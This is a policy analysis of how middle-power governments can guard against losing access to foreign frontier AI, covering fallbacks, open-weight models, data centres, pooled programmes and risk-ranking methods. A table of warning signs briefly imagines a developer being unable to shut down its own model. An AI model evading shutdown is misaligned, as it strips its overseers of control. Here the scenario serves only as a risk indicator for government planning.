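A hospital manager planning for 90 days without any closed American model needs a replacement that works from the first day. Governments have five main ways to provide one or to make losing access less likely. The cheapest needs little more than diplomats and lawyers, while the most ambitious would cost about $500 billion.

| Option | Rough cost | Main risk it reduces | What the country still depends on |
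|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | $500 billion over four years | Losing the best models | American chips and, at first, American coding tools |
| Host foreign data centres | $40 billion per gigawatt, often shared with investors | Shortage of computing power | Foreign chips, operators and models |
| Run open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden cut-off, foreign access to data | Foreign chips and future model releases |
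| Pool resources with other states | €30 billion for the EU's planned sites, far less for a shared testing team | Costs too high for one state, weak bargaining position | Foreign chips and the other members |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Little money, but political concessions | Cut-off without notice, price rises | The supplier and its government keeping their word |

### Which layers a country can control

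A country can control some layers of its AI infrastructure while depending on foreign suppliers for others. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer is in Bristol, has British operators and keeps its data under British law, but its chips come from Nvidia. If the US government blocked sales of those chips to Britain, the country would struggle to replace Isambard-AI with a faster machine.

About 70% of projects in national AI programmes involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partners are American, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the April 2026 edition of the CNAS index. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of disclosed investment, so most other programmes are small. The index concludes that countries that build data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly shift their dependence to another layer of American technology.

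That can still be a good exchange, because installed chips are much harder to take away than a cloud account.

### Training a frontier model

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and cite projections of one to three billion dollars for late 2027. Dozens of governments could afford that, but the final training run is a small part of what a leading developer spends.

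Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Schwab and colleagues had put Mistral's models below the same threshold. Mistral is therefore probably held back less by the size of its final training runs than by a shortage of computing power for earlier experiments and of people who know which experiments to try.

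In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that the whole effort would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Leicht wrote the essay days after the June 2026 shutdown and warns that the computing figures could be off by a lot.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
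| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to American coding agents | $3 billion |

Staff would be expensive because the project could not offer them shares that might rise sharply in value. Leicht expects about 150 senior researchers to each want $5–8 million a year in cash.

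The total is large but within reason, at $125 billion a year, or about half a percent of the combined output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely members. American technology companies are spending more than five times that annual figure on computing clusters this year. In a June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. By that estimate, the total is now closer to $600 billion.

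Money and chips may not be enough to build a frontier model. Leicht notes that SpaceXAI, which owns some of the world's largest clusters, rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and that infighting has held back Meta's laboratory. A coalition of governments would have to do better than both companies while answering to several parliaments, so Leicht's hope of a frontier model within about two years of launch looks optimistic.

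The United States could also refuse to sell chips or coding agents to the project. Leicht suggests that members respond by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, but that would use up most of their leverage on one project. Leicht thinks no treasury would agree to pay and that the project probably won't happen.

A cheaper plan is to stay some months behind the frontier on purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, matching today's best model in two years would take an eighth of the computing power. Leicht rejects this plan, arguing that a weaker model is no substitute if the United States withholds its best models, and that other countries can buy the better ones if it doesn't.

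That argument leaves out temporary cut-offs like the one in June, when a model six months out of date would still be useful to a hospital. Leicht was more favourable in *Import Imperatives*, an essay from earlier in 2026, which suggested that European allies might keep a developer like Mistral as a joint fallback. A better objection to paying for such a developer is that Chinese companies already give away comparable or stronger models.

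### Hosting foreign data centres

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion. At that price, the planned five-gigawatt campus in the Emirates would cost about $200 billion, more than the country has invested in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. HUMAIN, a Saudi state company, plans to spend over $100 billion towards 2.2 gigawatts of capacity. Kenya has much less money, so it works with foreign partners and offers them geothermal power.

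Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats hosting data centres as one part of a wider strategy. It argues that energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient of AI, because energy could be the main bottleneck by 2030, even for the United States. It also argues that domestic data centres give a country some more sovereignty even if foreign firms build them.

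Hosting servers does little to reduce a country's dependence unless the country writes the benefit into the contract. Local servers would not have preserved access to Anthropic's models under the June order. The order bound the company itself, so customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else.

A government could let a foreign company build a 100-megawatt site on condition that the state can take over 5% of the machines in an emergency. Those machines would draw five megawatts, about as much as Isambard-AI. To use them, the government would also need to keep an open-weight model and employ people who can run it. It would then have a fallback that the investor mostly paid for. The investor would probably want something in return, such as lower taxes, and might otherwise build in a neighbouring country.

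### Running open-weight models at home

Woodward and Rogoyski think states with little AI industry should give up on training frontier models and buy the capacity to run models instead. They estimate that domestic computers for government and essential services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost single-digit millions. Testing models and training people to operate them would cost tens of millions a year.

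Quite small states can afford the hardware. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters imply $30,000–50,000 per chip, including the equipment around it, so 64 chips would cost roughly $2–3 million. They would draw about 100 kilowatts. One installation can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a government might want several. Twenty, split between two cities, would take 1,280 chips and cost about $40–65 million, plus staff. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip, but most middle powers could afford even double the price.

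Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of computing speed) within a year of the plan's launch in January 2025. A separate £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer for 2030. The government's Sovereign AI Unit began a £500 million investment programme for British firms in April 2026, and a group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer and plans to release it in late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that none of this guarantees access to American frontier models, and that official documents don't claim the spending will achieve parity with them.

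India concentrates on applying AI. It supports developers such as Sarvam, whose models are trained on Indian languages and are already used in health and education. A clinic in Tamil Nadu may benefit more from a modest model that handles Tamil well than from a more capable one that doesn't. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, also gives start-ups and researchers subsidised access to chips. But India still buys the chips abroad and relies partly on foreign capital.

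How much a country loses by falling back on an open-weight model depends on the task. In British cyber tests, the best open-weight model now roughly matches a closed model released five months earlier. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that in most applications a six-month-old model is nearly as valuable as the newest, because organisations are held back mainly by old workflows, missing data and internal resistance. For example, a tax office that uses AI to flag suspected fraud gains little from better flags if it has too few inspectors to investigate them.

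A lag matters more in cyber defence because attackers use new models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". The lag would also grow if the supply of open-weight models stopped. A team that was five months behind would be 17 months behind after a year without a new model.

A downloaded model needs preparation before it can serve as a fallback. Staff have to check that the copy is genuine, store it in more than one place, connect it to the hospital's or ministry's own software, and rewrite instructions that suited the old model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly testing the switch to the fallback. A hospital could run on it for one day every three months and record which tasks fail, so that staff find the problems before an emergency.

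### Whether open-weight models will stay available

The best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers may not keep releasing them. In mid-November 2026 Alibaba, which had been one of the main suppliers of open-weight models, launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its parameters, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). A developer whose models rival the best American ones has an obvious reason to charge for access, though one closed release doesn't show that Alibaba has abandoned open-weight models. Leicht also questions whether Chinese companies would remain so generous once other countries depended on them.

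American restrictions are the other danger. The July 2026 letter from the Little Tech Association opposed limits on open-weight models. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others also opposed them in a joint statement, which argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides have commercial motives. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese models, while Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out the computers.

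Copies that governments had already downloaded would be safe, but Washington could ban American cloud companies from running Chinese models and American websites from distributing them. It could also sell chips only to buyers who agree not to use those models. The cloud ban alone would affect many users, because few organisations own 64 AI chips. The Little Tech letter itself says that people will usually use models this large through specialised providers, even when the parameters are public.

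Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should keep their own copies of a model's parameters and own enough hardware to run them. A government could also keep a weaker model from a country it trusts, such as one of Mistral's, in case using a Chinese model became politically impossible. Storing a second model costs almost nothing, though adapting and testing it takes staff time.

### Pooling resources with other states

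The European Union has the largest pooled programme. Its InvestAI plan aims to mobilise €200 billion, and originally included four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. The gigafactory plan has since grown to seven sites for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). That is about €4.3 billion per site, in line with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a cluster of that size.

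If the seven gigafactories keep their planned size, they will have about 700,000 chips in total. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000, and the company plans to reach a million. The gigafactories would give Europe a lot of capacity to run and adapt models, but they would have less than a quarter of the chips in Leicht's frontier project.

European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry. If the difference is eight cents per kilowatt-hour, a 150-megawatt site pays about $105 million more a year, which is small compared with the billions it costs to build.

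Pooling works best against problems that strike members at different times, such as a fire or a bankrupt supplier. An American cut-off would probably hit all members at once, so if three small states each need 1,000 chips to keep essential services running, a shared centre would still need 3,000. The members would save mainly on buildings, specialists and testing. Those savings are worthwhile because few people can test a frontier model, and one search of a model for backdoors can serve all three states.

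If countries share a data centre, the one that hosts it would probably be tempted to serve its own hospitals first in a crisis. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Germany and France restricted exports of face masks even to other EU members. Splitting the machines between two of the participating countries would help, as would an agreed order of priority.

Chatham House thinks sharing works best among states that face common threats, trust one another and can enforce collective discipline. Small groups, such as the Nordic countries, may manage this more easily than the EU. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) also favours small partnerships, built around complementary strengths. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that middle powers together can preserve a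 meaningful choice between the two.

Cooperation of this kind is already growing. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* introduces a database of agreements between middle powers and finds a rapid increase in technology agreements. But signing an agreement is much easier than building something. The Emirates are going further by financing a supercomputer in India, but it uses American chips, so Washington could still affect its future.

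### Negotiating guaranteed access

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht divides the danger from a foreign supplier into overcharging, rationing and a complete cut-off, each of which needs a different remedy.

A country needs to be able to switch models to avoid being overcharged. It can build software that sits between its staff and the model, so that engineers can replace the model without rebuilding everything else. Rationing is harder to prevent. A developer short of computing power may favour its own research or domestic customers, and Leicht notes that an exporter can always claim a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. Buying from suppliers whose data centres are in different countries helps, as does reserving capacity in advance. No contract can rule out a cut-off, so a country also needs a domestic fallback. It can stockpile chips and open-weight models, although Leicht's claim that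 nobody can stockpile AI capability does hold for a closed model's answers.

Leicht wants governments to sign framework agreements with the main developers. The agreements would cover direct supply to ministries and set minimum terms for private firms, which have little power to negotiate alone. Existing deals between developers and countries are mostly too narrow for this. Leicht considered the technology agreement between Britain and the United States the closest model, but the US government had paused it.

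Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback. Two American suppliers would protect a customer if one failed, which is a real possibility because the leading developers have borrowed heavily and depend on investors' confidence. Adding a Chinese supplier would also protect the customer against a US government order to cut off service, but many Western governments could not let a Chinese supplier handle sensitive data.

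The drawbacks of seeking guaranteed access are mostly political. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from Forethought, argues that middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses. That threat would be more convincing from Brazil than from Denmark. The blog post guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, considers a coalition whose members would bargain jointly, using the chokepoints they control. Nobody has tried this, and the post acknowledges that such a coalition would be hard to build.

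Supporters of imported AI think countries can rely on it without surrendering. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) argues that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* applies the idea in its title to Australia's access to frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski use a similar term, "managed interdependence", for what the stronger national programmes achieve. These countries control how they use AI, on what data and under whose law, and they have credible fallbacks. Without the fallbacks, their position would be little different from ordinary dependence.

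### Trading industrial strengths for access

In Leicht's preferred strategy, allies would buy access to models built by American companies and supply what the models cannot, such as factories, laboratories and data centres. Leicht told Reed, for example, that somebody still has to test and manufacture any medicine that AI designs. Allies that did such work well would be hard to replace, so the United States would have a reason to keep supplying them with AI.

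Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, rejects this plan in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She was replying in October to a newer essay by Leicht, "Alliance Engine", which encourages joint ventures between European manufacturers and American developers and, by her account, also recommends subsidies and looser rules on industrial data. She argues that the plan would extend Europe's dependence from cloud computing to manufacturing.

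A second article, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), explains why a contract would not protect the Europeans. The side with better alternatives has more bargaining power and gets more of the profit. A manufacturer that has rebuilt its operations around one company's model no longer has a good alternative, and circumstances change too much for a contract to hold for long. Caffarra compares this to app stores. Europeans expected fair terms because an app store needs apps, but with only two stores and two million apps, the stores had more bargaining power.

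Suppose a German machine maker pays €1 million a year for a model that is worth €5 million a year to it. An equally good rival model costs the same, but switching would cost €6 million in new software and retraining. Over a three-year contract, the supplier could raise its price to almost €3 million a year before the company would save money by switching. If the company had designed its systems so that switching cost only €300,000, the supplier could raise its price by at most about €100,000 a year.

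Caffarra is therefore right about what happens after lock-in, but companies can do a lot to avoid lock-in. Caffarra points to open-weight models as an alternative, and Leicht recommends software that makes models interchangeable, so they agree on this more than their tone suggests. They disagree more about what Europe should build. Caffarra wants it to have its own AI infrastructure, which would face the same costs and need for imported chips that limit every other programme. Leicht thinks mutual dependence is the best realistic protection, but concedes in *The Moonshot* that no economic incentive truly binds an administration as volatile as the current American one.

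Easy switching also doesn't protect trade secrets, because a company that changes supplier cannot take back what the old one has seen. Caffarra warns that a model embedded in a factory would take in the factory's designs, prices, customer contracts and correspondence, and doubts that this information would stay local. The machine maker could use an American model for marketing and routine programming, and process its production data with an open-weight model run in its own building.

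## Deciding which risks to address first

Few governments can afford all of these protections at once, so they need to put them in order. The scores in a national risk register combine only likelihood and impact, so a ranking based on them would leave out how much difference the government's own spending would make, how soon the harm could come, and whether anyone could reverse it.

### What a high score leaves out

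Suppose a country's average expected loss is $500 million a year from a possible blockade of Taiwan and $40 million a year from a possible loss of the AI its hospitals use. Stockpiling chips for $50 million a year would reduce the expected loss from a blockade by 1%, or $5 million a year. A fallback for the hospitals would cost $10 million a year and reduce their expected loss by three-quarters, or $30 million a year. The hospitals should come first, even though the expected loss from a blockade is much larger.

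A small state can do little to make a Californian laboratory safer, but even a slight reduction in the risk of the worst AI accidents can be worth paying for. If $5 million spent on joint testing lowered the chance of an accident that would kill a million of the country's people by one in 100,000, it would save ten lives on average, at $500,000 each. Rich governments often spend more than that to prevent one road death. However, nobody can measure such a small reduction in risk, so the argument is stronger for a modest contribution to shared work than for a large national programme.

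To judge urgency, officials need to compare the time until the harm with the time it takes to prepare. A government is already late if a harm is two years away and preparation takes three, but it can wait to prepare for a harm six months away if preparation takes a week. Clancy and Naugle point out that chips, electricity, water and skilled staff take different lengths of time to add, so a country with plenty of chips can still lack the power or cooling water to run them. If a government orders computers now but doesn't start hiring engineers until the computers arrive, it won't have a fallback until the engineers are ready.

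By mid-2027, attackers may have an open-weight model that can complete Britain's hardest cyber range. A tax office that needs two years to replace its unsupported software cannot finish in time, but it can add a second login check within weeks. It should start both now and expect only the login check to help next year.

A government should act on weaker evidence when the harm would be permanent. AISI warns that publishing the parameters of a dangerous model creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", so other countries have to prepare before the release. A government should ask for stronger evidence before spending money it cannot recover, for example on a data centre that may turn out not to be needed. Cheap, reversible steps that keep an option open, such as downloading a model before someone restricts it, should come early even if the risks they address have low scores.

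### Carnegie's four futures

The right order also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes four possible futures based on two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium". The premium is how much better the top models are than cheap substitutes such as open-weight ones.

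Carnegie's "Chokepoint World" combines fast progress with a large gap, and the names of the other futures suggest which of the remaining combinations each one fits. The last column is inferred from the evidence on each risk and is not part of the Carnegie framework.

| Future | Progress | Gap | Risks likely to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Access withdrawal, pressure from allies, military disadvantage |
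| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | AI-assisted attacks, accidents, sudden loss of export jobs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | High prices, unequal terms, foreign access to data |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Slow adoption, ordinary security failures, wasted investment |

In Chokepoint World, large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and American developers learn to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. Winter-Levy expects the US government to have the motive and the means to restrict access to the best systems, especially once their cyber and military abilities far exceed those of Anthropic's Mythos. Allied government agencies might get some access, but the public would get very little.

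If progress were fast and the gap small, a cut-off would do much less damage, because a country could switch to a model nearly as good. But criminals could use that model too, and foreign clients could quickly automate the work they now buy from call centres. With slow progress and a large gap, a supplier could charge high prices for years, though customers would have time to negotiate. With slow progress and a small gap, a country's success would depend mostly on how well it used AI that everyone could get.

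By late 2026 AI was progressing fast, and open-weight models were fairly close behind the closed frontier. Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a general index. The gap is wider in cyber security, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. It is also wider for governments that cannot use Chinese models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 177 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's measure.

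The same lag in months also leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. Carnegie's two variables are therefore not fully independent, as Winter-Levy acknowledges.

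Several futures can also apply to the same country at once. Its tax office may find last year's model good enough, while its cyber defence team needs the newest. A government should therefore judge how much lagging behind the newest models matters for each essential service separately.

The main disagreement is over whether the gap will stay small. The Austrian institute oiip describes a "rubber band" effect in which open models keep catching up, at least for now, and argues that other states can get enough capability for their strategic needs without building frontier models. But some of that progress may depend on access that American companies are trying to cut off. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If such training explains much of their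 progress and American developers stop it, the gap could widen quickly.

Experts also disagree about who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, an American think tank's survey of more than 350 people, found that 46% expected only two or three actors, while 54% expected dozens. Only 10% chose a score near the middle of the scale, so a government that planned for the average answer would be preparing for a future that few of them expect. More than 80% expected poorly coordinated AI governance, which is a good reason not to rely on a world treaty.

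*The future of AI*, a study by the European think tank CFG, recommends testing policies against a range of futures rather than a single forecast. One of its own scenarios, "The Plateau", shows why. In it, models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors and a shortage of data limits progress, so Europe gains ground with cheap open models. The real 2026 went very differently, but a government that had also planned for faster progress would have been ready for it.

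Winter-Levy argues that control of a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that are most dangerous for middle powers. The article cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as one example of a large bet that paid off. But successful bets are easier to remember than failures such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1982 and ran for a decade without giving Japan a lasting lead in AI. Most countries also have no chokepoint to develop, and those that do would find it hard to use against the United States.

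### Expected loss and worst regret

A government has to decide what to buy without knowing which future is coming. Suppose it is considering a fallback system for its hospitals in case the country loses access to foreign AI. With the fallback, the country loses $20 million if access continues and $40 million if access ends, including the cost of the fallback. Without it, the country loses nothing if access continues and $100 million if access ends.

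| Plan | Loss if access continues | Loss if access ends | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a fallback | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 10 | 6 |

To find the expected loss, officials multiply each loss by its probability and add the results. If the chance of withdrawal is 10%, the fallback's expected loss is 2.2 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4), while building nothing has an expected loss of 1. At 40%, the figures are 2.8 and 4. Both plans have an expected loss of 2.5 at 25%, so the fallback has the lower expected loss whenever withdrawal is more likely than that.

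The 25% threshold applies to the chance of withdrawal over the fallback's whole life. If the equipment lasts five years, a yearly chance of about 5.6% is enough to reach it. A government that puts the yearly chance at 10% should therefore build the fallback.

The other rule, minimax regret, needs no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. A plan's regret is the difference between what it loses and what the best plan would have lost in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. If access continues, building the fallback has a regret of 2. If access ends, building nothing has a regret of 6, because the government loses 10 when it could have lost 4. Under this rule, the government builds the fallback, however likely withdrawal is.

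Officials who use expected loss assume that they have a believable probability and that one loss of 10 is as bad as ten losses of 1. The second assumption may be wrong for a small state. If losing 10 at once would force hospitals to close for good, officials might count it as 20, which would make the fallback the better choice at any probability above about 11%.

Officials who use minimax regret assume that their list includes every plausible outcome and no far-fetched ones, which gives anyone seeking funding a reason to add a terrible scenario. The method also ignores probabilities. If the chance of withdrawal were only 1%, it would still favor building the fallback, even though the expected loss would be about twenty times that of building nothing.

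Adding a plan that nobody chooses can also change which plan the rule selects. Suppose an American supplier offers an exclusive deal that would gain the country 10 if access continues and lose it 20 if access ends. If access continues, the government would now regret missing that gain, so the worst regret rises to 12 for the fallback and to 10 for building nothing. The deal's worst regret is 16. The rule now selects building nothing, although the fallback and the danger have not changed.

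A sensible government would use both rules. If its experts put the chance of withdrawal between 30% and 60%, expected loss is enough to justify the fallback, because the whole range is above the 25% threshold. If they put it between 5% and 50%, the range includes the threshold, and regret is a reasonable tie-breaker, since the fallback wastes at most 2 and having none could add 6 to the loss. If they all agree that the chance is below 1%, the government should not use regret to override their judgment.

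The size of the losses needs as much attention as the probability. If the fallback worked badly and left a loss of 8 instead of 4, withdrawal would have to be at least 50% likely to justify the fallback, and the two plans would have equal regret. A hospital can find out how well its fallback works by running on it for a day, which is much easier than predicting American policy.

### Signs that should change the order

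Governments should decide in advance which events would change their priorities, because bad news is easy to explain away after it arrives. The thresholds here are examples.

| Sign | What should move up the list | Who could watch for it |
|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model matches a leading closed model within nine months | Agreements on access, joint bargaining | Testing institute |
| An American order cuts off foreign users alone | Domestic fallbacks | Embassy in Washington |
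| AI breaks into a well-run network with active defenders | Cyber staff, replacement of old software | National cyber team |
| A developer cannot shut down its own model | Emergency contacts, offline payments | Testing institute and central bank |
| Delivery times for AI chips double | Stocks of chips and spare parts | Trade ministry |
| Exports of office work fall for a year | Retraining, tax changes | Finance ministry |

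Some events should change a government's estimates of several risks at once. In the CFR survey, more than 60% of respondents said a serious AI accident would concentrate frontier capability in fewer hands. An accident abroad should therefore raise a government's estimate of the risk that access will be withdrawn, as well as the risk of further accidents. More than 65% said a major open-source release at the frontier would spread capability. That would make withdrawal less harmful but attacks easier.

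The gap between open and closed models is probably the most useful sign, but it is easy to misread because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Officials should therefore compare the gap at each release, or track its yearly peak.

The measure also covers only closed models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies kept their best models to themselves or sold them only to selected partners, the published gap could shrink while the real gap grew. Officials could then conclude that they were safe just as Chokepoint World was beginning. A government needs access to unreleased models, or an ally with access, to notice that the two gaps differ.

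Testing institutes are good at measuring what a model can do now, but they cannot reliably predict the next jump in capability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then beat the new trend by a wide margin. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared.

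A testing institute also cannot tell a government whether Washington will issue another order, and it cannot make developers act on its findings. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers, and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk.

Forecasters can help with political questions if officials word them precisely. For example, officials could ask "Will the United States bar foreign users from any closed model for at least 30 days before the end of 2027?", which has a clear answer and a deadline, rather than "Will AI make Portugal insecure?" In the fallback example, forecasters would only need to judge whether the chance was above or below 25%.

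A government can test forecasters by checking whether about one in five of the events they rate at 20% happen. Forecasts of rare events are much harder to test. If a forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated events a 1% chance per year, one should happen about every five years, so it would take decades to tell whether the right figure was 1% or 2%. Forecasts of catastrophic AI accidents have this problem, and the AI systems would change long before the record was good enough to use.

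Scenario exercises cost little and can expose risks that nobody has thought to forecast. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises one that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, helped run. The results need to reach the people who run essential services, but *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), by the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports that only a little over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers to look for new threats. A ministry that changes its priorities should therefore tell hospitals and power companies directly.

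### Three countries with different priorities

South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Malawi show how much the order of priorities can vary. South Korea supplies memory chips and depends on its alliance with the United States, the Emirates host foreign data centres, and Malawi is a low-income country that imports its AI.

| Country | Start now | Build over the next few years | Leave for later |
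|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Rare-earth stocks, fallback models | Lead in memory chips | Matching the American frontier |
| United Arab Emirates | Data copies abroad, protection of power and water | Computers reserved for the state | Full size of the AI campus |
| Malawi | Software updates, login checks, offline payments | Cyber staff, disease surveillance | National AI data centre |

For South Korea, the nearest deadline is 10 January 2027, when China's pause on its wider rare-earth controls ends. Chip factories need fairly small amounts of these metals, so even a few weeks of extra buying could help, and companies can use the stocks later if nothing happens. South Koreans also use AI heavily, so losing access to it would be costly, and the country can afford domestic fallbacks. Agencies that cannot use a Chinese model could download Amazon's Ergo now, though it is about six months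 behind.

South Korea's lead in memory chips matters over a longer period. Chatham House recommends that middle powers with industrial strengths specialise until they become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, which South Korea has nearly done. Its position gives Washington a reason to keep supplying it with AI, but would not help a hospital on the day of a cut-off. If American orders began to exempt countries that supply chips, South Korea could spend less on fallbacks and more on keeping its lead.

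The Emirates face a more immediate danger, since Iranian drones have already hit data centres there and Iran threatened more attacks in November. The government cannot stop a war between Iran and the United States, but it can reduce the damage. Keeping copies of hospital and bank records in another country is cheap and takes much less time than building underground sites. The country gets most of its drinking water from desalination plants, which need power, so an attack on the power supply could harm residents far more than the loss of a data centre. The plants and their power supply should therefore get air defences first.

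The planned AI campus is a large bet on continued demand. Building it in stages makes sense because a slow future with cheap models might leave part of it idle, while Chokepoint World would make it more valuable. Each gigawatt costs about $40 billion, so the Emirates and their partners keep that much money uncommitted for every gigawatt they postpone. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China. Reserving some of the campus's machines for the state would be a more realistic goal than controlling every layer of the AI stack.

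A fallback like the one in the example would make little sense for Malawi today. If hospitals and ministries barely use AI, losing it might cost 1 instead of 10, while the fallback costs at least 2 whatever happens. Building no fallback is then the better choice under both rules. But attackers can already use AI against Malawi's old computers, so updates and login checks come first. Offline payments would also help during a power cut, and disease surveillance is useful whether or not AI makes biological attacks more likely.

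Malawi would still benefit from using AI, and cost will probably determine which models it uses. African developers weigh price, availability and how much control they keep when they choose a model, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). In June, Axios reported that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 ranked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the cost. Some useful models are small enough to run on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, so no foreign government could switch the service off.

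The order in which Malawi addresses these risks would change as it came to rely on AI. Its government could keep a list of public services that use a foreign model and ask each one every year how long it could operate without the model. If a hospital or the tax office answers "less than a week", the government should start paying for a fallback, perhaps one shared with neighbouring countries.
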